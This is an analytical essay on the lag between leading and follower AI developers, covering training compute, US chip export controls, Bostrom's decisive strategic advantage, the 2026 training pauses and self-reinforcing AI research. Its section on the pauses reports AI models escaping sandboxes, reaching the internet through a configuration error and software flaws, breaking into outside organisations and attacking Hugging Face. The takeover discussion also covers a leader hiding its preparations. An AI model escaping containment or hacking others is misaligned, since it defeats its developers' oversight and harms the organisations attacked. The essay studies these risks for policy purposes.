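By these estimates, OpenAI used 11 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, and about 15 times as much as DeepSeek or Z.ai used for their models.

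Epoch AI's best guess is that training costs fall tenfold each year, which implies that such a follower would lag by about a year. Three pairs of models allow a rough test of this estimate.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that passed its score | Compute ratio | Predicted lag | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8 | 11 months | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 23 months | 7 months |
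| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 | 11, if K2.6 used as much as K2.5 | 13 months | 8 months |

Each time, the followers caught up sooner than predicted. Distillation and published methods probably helped them, and the estimates for the closed models may be too high. Grok 4 is also a special case because GPT-5 soon beat it with far less compute.

Compute for the final training run has therefore been a weak constraint on followers so far. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the best Chinese open-weight score rose from 142 to 148, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose only from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Labs can also choose small runs, as OpenAI did when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP despite facing no export controls.

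The comparison is harder for later models because Epoch AI's May data give no training compute for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. In its launch post for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and claims that its new design and training recipe use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. If costs fall tenfold a year, a 2.5-fold gain is worth just under five months. But Moonshot AI has published a technical report on the model, so the leaders can copy whatever works.

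### Experiments, customers and copies

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one of them had a million and ran them at 40% of peak speed, Kimi K2.5's training run would take about four hours and GPT-5's about two days. No lab could spread a single run that efficiently over a million chips, but these times are so short that the leaders must use most of their compute for something else.

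Much research compute goes to experiments, even at followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. In theory, a follower that can copy what has worked should use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

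Serving customers also takes compute, because a model uses some for every answer. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, ran short of compute in January 2026 after GLM-4.7 attracted a surge of users, according to The Edge Singapore. It cut the daily number of new subscriptions to its coding assistant to 20% of its earlier level. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot AI also ran short after launching Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions.

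A developer can also use its chips to run copies of its own model. With ten times as many chips as a follower, it can run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model, and so check ten times as much software for flaws or try ten times as many research ideas. A follower that has matched a released model but has fewer chips can use the same capability only on a smaller scale.

### Who owns the chips?

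Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including every Chinese company, owned at most 29%. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, most of it in chips of its own design (Epoch AI estimates 3.1 to 4.5 million).

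The five owners rent out many of their chips, so owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The combined share used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was therefore under a quarter, and Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's stock. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

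The five owners' share is likely to keep growing, because the largest cloud companies are racing to invest what The Decoder puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Chinese companies have added capacity partly by renting it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projected that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). It made the projection before the new rental rule could take effect.

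### Export controls up to December 2026

US policy on chip exports has shifted back and forth. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In November 2025 the White House blocked Nvidia from selling China the B30A, a scaled-down chip that can still train large models in big clusters, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, relaxed its policy for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau decides case by case whether to license sales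 of these chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse.

China has restricted purchases as well. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. The Chinese government's own policy therefore causes some of the country's shortage of Nvidia chips.

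The large gap in the American rules was that Chinese companies could rent time on advanced chips owned by others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified in May that exporters need a licence to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. But the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

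The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses that position. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

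At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, and a 3-trillion-parameter model would probably take much longer. The limit is therefore too low to train a competitive flagship model, but it allows smaller jobs, such as running experiments and serving some customers. Because it applies to one data centre, or to several that share a workload, a company might also be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected data centres.

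The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Data centres that already rented out more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau will judge applications case by case.

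The rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government. China's foreign ministry said the measure broke understandings between the two countries and promised a response, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

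### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot AI

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. Sources told Reuters that the model has roughly 3 trillion parameters and that better safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

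The rental rule cannot have caused much of this delay, because it took effect in the month the model was due and existing data centres had 90 days to comply. If the sources are right, distillation safeguards caused the delay so far, and the chip rule will cause the rest.

Moonshot AI is more exposed to the rule because it rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A source told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. The company has looked for more capacity in Europe, and The Information reported that it scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

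These accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company had commented to Reuters. A chip shortage is also a less embarrassing explanation for a late model than a failed training run. But other reports suggest that suppliers took the rule seriously. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and a Bloomberg finding that the region had surplus computing capacity.

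### Huawei chips as a substitute

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 and had to delay its release. Z.ai's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was using more domestic chips to meet demand, according to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* reports that Moonshot AI's disclosures for Kimi K3 suggest it used export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from a second supplier it did not name.

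Huawei's chips are far slower than Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware reports 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin R200. If the Rubin figures are also for 4-bit arithmetic, the Rubin is about 17 to 25 times as fast. The Ascend moves data to and from its memory about a fifth as fast as the Rubin, but its links to other chips are nearly as fast as Nvidia's.

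A developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, if Huawei can make enough and the system runs for months without failing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether this will work. He says that Moonshot AI and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips overseas, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Supply could tighten further, as US senators have proposed making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

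### Could the lag grow to nine months?

Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It starts from Mozilla's September figure, which it gives as three to six months, and adds the effects of scarcer chips and harder distillation. It neither shows a calculation nor attributes one to anyone. It also cites the Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, but part of that gap came from the change of tests in October.

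Moonshot AI's own forecast leads to a similar figure. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows daily until the company's next release. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3 was, the average lag would be about 186 days (six months) with a major release every six months, and about 278 days (nine months) with one every twelve. These figures are for Moonshot alone, and a strong model from DeepSeek or Alibaba between its releases would shorten the lag for China as a whole.

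A nine-month lag would be a small change on CAISI's scale, where the Chinese lag was already eight months in spring 2026, but a threefold increase on the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December.

### Do controls lengthen the lag?

The case that limits on computing power don't hold followers back rests partly on companies that can buy any chip and still trail. Amazon and Meta are among the five largest owners of AI compute. Yet Amazon's best open-weight model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, and in September Meta was only level with DeepSeek on the ECI. Talent and research choices evidently matter a great deal. Scarcity may also encourage efficiency. One commentator quoted by The Decoder says that Moonshot AI built Mooncake, its in-house computing software, because it had too few chips. He argues that a small lab can then reduce the compute needed to make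 a strong model, "even if it can't afford to serve one".

Supporters of export controls can reply that nobody has yet tested strict ones. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, credits Moonshot AI's small team with making up for much of its compute deficit, but adds that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If DePue is right, Chinese labs achieved the short lags of 2026 with good chips, so those lags are weak evidence of what the labs could do without them.

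The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. If China lost the quarter of its compute that it was expected to rent, and efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, its developers would fall only another month and a half behind. They would have to lose more than 60% of their compute to fall another five months behind. The formula overstated the lag in all three tests above, so the true effect could be even smaller. But Moonshot AI could lose far more than a quarter of its compute. The lag would also keep growing if Chinese labs could not add compute. A follower whose training compute stayed flat while the leaders doubled theirs every year would fall another three and a half months behind each year.

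Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions later. He also told VOA that the two American measures should affect different releases. Blocking distillation affects the last stages of training, so it should delay smaller updates first, while limits on renting computing power affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models. Delays to smaller updates in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of chip limits.

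A better test would compare developers by how much they relied on overseas chips. If the rule matters, the lag should grow more for Moonshot AI and Alibaba than for DeepSeek after February 2027, measured on the same set of tests. Analysts would also need estimates of each new model's training compute. If a company's lag stayed the same while its compute fell, that would support the sceptics. If its compute kept rising, a steady lag would only mean that the chips were still getting through. Chan's own benchmark is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If one released in 2027 were no further behind than Kimi K3 was, the controls would have lost most of their effect on the lag, though they could still limit how many people the model could serve.

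## What could a developer do with a lead of a few months?

A leading developer can use a head start to gain power over others or to make its systems safer. The length of the lead limits what it can do. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets a new record, a rival typically matches it in about 90 days. The best Chinese models follow after three to eight months, depending on the tests.

### Bostrom's argument

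In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. In chapter 5 he asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would gain such an advantage. His answer depends on how far ahead the leader is, how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and what the leader would choose to do.

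How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of the transition to superintelligence. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's distinction between a fast transition of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries. A leader with a few months' head start would finish a transition that takes days before anyone else began, but if the transition takes decades, several projects would stay close together throughout.

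In Bostrom's example of a moderate transition, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A follower six months behind reaches the self-improvement point in month 15, three months after the leader has reached strong superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this lead would be enough for the leader to disable its rivals.

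With the 90-day lead typical of today's closed labs, the follower would reach the self-improvement point just as the leader finished. If every stage took ten times as long, the follower would be nine-tenths of the way through the last stage when the leader finished, and the leader would have little advantage to exploit. A three-month lead could therefore be decisive or trivial, depending on how long the stages take.

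Followers can also learn from the leader during the transition, which shrinks the gap. Bostrom expects this to be harder than in earlier races, because a project that relies on AI systems for most of its work has fewer staff who might leak its secrets when they talk, quarrel or change jobs.

A leader with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom lists several reasons why people hold back: they gain less from each extra unit of wealth or power, they follow rules instead of maximising, they are unsure what will happen, their organisations disagree internally, and conquest is expensive. He thinks few of these restraints would apply to a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals. Most would still apply if a company's staff controlled its AI.

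OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026 that they favour a competitive ecosystem over a race with one winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and governments may see the matter differently from companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead of China.

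### Past technology races

Bostrom supports his estimate of the gap with a table of twentieth-century races. These are the first two countries to get each technology.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
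| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

Bostrom concludes that a leader is usually a few months to a few years ahead of the runner-up. The leads now measured in AI are at the short end of that range. The third competitor often succeeded much later. China, for example, became the third country to put a person in space in 2003, 42 years after the first two.

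The nuclear gaps depend on what counts as having the technology, much as AI lags depend on which release date an analyst uses. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955. The gap was nine months if the 1953 device counts and three years if it does not. Spies shortened the fission gap by passing American designs to Moscow.

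The table is good evidence that a determined state can match a rival's military technology within a few years. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the same two superpowers fill the first two places in every row and governments funded all the projects. Bostrom also chose technologies of military importance, so the table leaves out commercial products, which competitors may copy more quickly. Unlike a bomb or rocket, an AI system might also help to design its successor.

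None of these leads let its holder dominate the world, not even the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. That counts against the idea that being first is enough, though readers who think superintelligence would be a far greater advantage than the bomb will not find it conclusive.

### Capability and deployed power

The nuclear monopoly also shows how long a new capability can take to become usable power. The United States had its largest technical lead at the start, when it had the fewest bombs. A year after Hiroshima it still had only a handful, and it needed bombers and bases within range of Soviet cities to deliver them.

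An AI developer would have a similar problem. A model that could design a better drone would still need a factory to build it, and running more copies of the model would require more chips, which are made in plants that take years to build. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. That is less than a tenth of what the US government spends on national defence in a year. AI companies have no armies, and the states where their data centres stand could cut off their power or arrest their managers.

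Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no factory and can create its own access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

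Amodei is describing a worry, not a measured result, and his scenario concerns AI systems that nobody controls. But a company that could do the same on purpose would have power without factories or soldiers. If its lead were typical, it would probably be the only one with that ability for just three months or so, and rivals' slightly weaker models could help defenders in the meantime. Governing the people who use the internet would also be much harder than disrupting it.

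### How rivals could respond

Other companies and states can react to a lead if they notice it. A government could take over a company, restrict its exports or, if it were hostile, sabotage its data centres. These responses take time, and public rankings don't include unreleased models, so a leader that kept quiet might finish its preparations before anyone acted. Independent evaluators working inside the labs, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September, would make secrecy harder.

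Rivals can also copy a lead that consists of software, since a thief with a model's weights needs only chips to run it. A stolen bomb design was less useful to the Soviet Union, which still had to produce its own plutonium. If a state stole the weights, the leader's remaining advantages would be any ability to run more copies and whatever it had learned since the theft.

Together, the runners-up may also be stronger than the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes this objection, which holds that big jumps in technology are rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Computing power gives a rough idea of the odds. A leader with a quarter of the world's AI chips, about Google's share, would have to use each one three times as productively as everyone else to match their combined output.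 With a tenth of the chips, it would have to be nine times as productive.

The leader does not have to produce more than all its followers combined, though, if it can read their discoveries and hide its own. The followers would need to pool their results to match it, and competing companies seldom do. But a leader that keeps its discoveries private by selling nothing must find money elsewhere. With a lead of a few months, the followers' combined output seems to matter more than the leader's secrecy, because a company needs longer than that to accumulate many private discoveries.

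### How long can a leader slow down?

A developer that wants to use its lead for caution can only use it up once. Suppose it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The follower catches up after

t = L ÷ (1 − r) months.

A developer with a three-month lead can stop development for three months before the follower catches up. At half speed, it stays ahead for six months but makes three months of progress in that time, so it has again delayed itself by three months. However the leader spreads the slowdown, the total delay equals the length of its lead.

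A leader gains more time by slowing down if its follower relies on copying it. If a leader with a three-month lead drops to half speed, and the follower slows to 80% of its normal speed because it has less to copy, the leader stays ahead for 3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 10 months and delays its own progress by five months. Stronger protection against distillation and theft therefore gives a leader more time for safety work as well as a longer commercial lead.

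Leads were longest when developers had the least to gain from extra time. In March 2023 an open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 kept the top score for 352 days, so OpenAI was better placed to pause than any leader since. Amodei, who did not sign, argues that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the deception and misbehaviour that researchers needed to study. By 2026 researchers had plenty of this behaviour to study, but the leading developer was only a few months ahead.

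### Anthropic ties pausing to its lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, previously committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

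The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
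| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant". It would also struggle to get clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up, because three companies are within about three months of the top and it cannot see rivals' unreleased models. In a close race with some careless rivals, which fairly describes the field in 2026, none of the three commitments would require a delay.

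There is also an argument for the change besides the fear of falling behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger burdensome measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people believe it was committing to pause unilaterally. He adds that Anthropic could always have revised the policy.

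Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The policy therefore limits only what outsiders can hold the company to.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the pause lasted a little more than two weeks and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August.

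That month, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, xAI released Grok 4.6, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but none took the lead on the ECI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, it scored two points higher than Anthropic's two-day-old Claude Fable 5.1, so the pause did no visible damage to OpenAI's position.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes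 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs. Even so, the episode shows that a pause of less than two weeks can produce useful safety work when the problem is specific.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into this pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On the Intelligence Index, OpenAI went from one point behind Anthropic in late October to three points behind in mid-November. Altman and Brockman say the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but outsiders cannot separate the effect of the pause from the effect of shelving Astra.

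On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers and users intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than 6–12 months.

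The table compares these slowdowns with two measured leads: the 90 days a rival typically takes to match a leading closed model, and the eight-month lag CAISI measured for Chinese developers. The last column shows how far the frontier advances in the same time at its recent rate of 14 ECI points a year.

| Slowdown | Length | Share of a 90-day lead | Share of an eight-month lead | Frontier progress in ECI points |
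|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | About 14 days | 16% | 6% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 42 days | 47% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Slowdown that Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 8 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 14 to 28 |

Each of the pauses is shorter than either lead. OpenAI's two pauses would each amount to about half a point on an index whose scores can be off by two points either way, so their effect is unlikely to be visible there. Anthropic's delay is riskier. On the Progress Index, where the best Chinese model was 93 days behind in December, it would also use up nearly half the lead over Chinese labs.

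These percentages are upper limits, because a pause in one stage of training does not stop the rest of a company's work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, but outsiders can't check this yet.

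### A slowdown of a year or two

In September Amodei proposed a slowdown far longer than any of these pauses. He argued that even an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what badly aligned models might do with greater abilities.

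No developer has a lead of a year, so no company could provide this delay alone. Amodei's plan accordingly has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some forms of this would need government support to be legal.
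- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

If American labs slowed down together, they would keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to China. Amodei's condition is that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants to protect the American lead with chip controls and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He estimates that lead at 6–12 months, so American labs acting alone could gain at most a year before Chinese developers caught up, unless those measures also slowed the Chinese developers.

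At first, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China later agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for American legislation based on this idea. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that the 14-day version,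 applied throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks the plan is far too modest. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. A lead of 6–12 months over China could cover much of the time needed if alignment takes a year or two, but would hardly matter if it takes ten.

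According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom's later work finds that the best time to wait before launching a superintelligence is often months or single-digit years. Longer delays are worthwhile only when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it moves very fast, the risk soon falls anyway, and if it moves very slowly, waiting gains little. His calculation weighs the risk against the lives that advanced AI might extend, so people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival would accept a longer wait.

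Critics also question whether a careful developer needs to lead at all. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that leading speeds up the field and that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic's standards are inadequate, spreading them does not justify racing to the front.

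Each company also decides how much of its lead to give up without knowing what the others are doing. Altman and Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It proposes using perplexity with other tests to set thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing adequate safeguards. If other labs published the same figure for their unreleased models, each could see how much of its lead it would lose by pausing.

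## Could AI that does AI research turn a short lead into a decisive one?

A four-month lead can be a small or an enormous advantage, depending on how much the leader improves in that time. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. If that keeps shortening the time between improvements, a four-month lead could become a decisive strategic advantage without getting any longer.

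### From months to multiples

Suppose that a capability doubles every D months, and that a follower is on the same path as the leader but L months behind. The leader's capability is then

2^(L ÷ D)

times the follower's. Time horizons are a capability of this kind. With a lag of four months, the leader's time horizon is twice the follower's if D is four months and 16 times if D is one month. If the leader can finish eight-hour tasks, the follower can finish four-hour tasks in the first case and half-hour tasks in the second.

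| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

In 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks double every 4.7 months, and Mozilla estimated 5.5 months for closed models in general. A rival typically takes 90 days to match a leading closed model. At those rates, a 90-day lead means a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for Chinese models means a difference of about three times. Time horizons would have to double every 27 days for a 90-day lead to mean a tenfold difference.

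These multiples depend on the scale as well as the models. Nobody knows how much more useful or dangerous a model becomes when its time horizon doubles, so a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as powerful.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The formula above treats the doubling time as fixed. If AI does part of the research, the doubling time may shrink as the models improve. A simple equation for this is

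dA/dt = cA^φ,

where A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, c sets the overall speed and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0, better models do nothing for research and capability rises by the same amount each month. If φ is 1, a model twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives a constant doubling time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

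If a follower is on the same curve L months behind the leader, the ratio between them depends on φ. It shrinks towards 1 when φ is below 1, stays constant when φ is exactly 1, and grows without bound when φ is above 1.

With φ = 2, c = 1/24 per month, a starting capability of 1 and a lag of four months, the leader's capability after t months is 24 ÷ (24 − t) and the follower's is 24 ÷ (28 − t). The ratio of leader to follower is therefore (28 − t) ÷ (24 − t). The last two columns show the ratio for weaker feedback with the same c.

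| Month | Leader (φ = 2) | Follower (φ = 2) | Ratio, φ = 2 | Ratio, φ = 1 | Ratio, φ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| 23 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 5.00 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

The lag is four months in every row, but the leader goes from 1.2 to 5 times the follower's capability. An analyst who tracked only the lag would miss this change.

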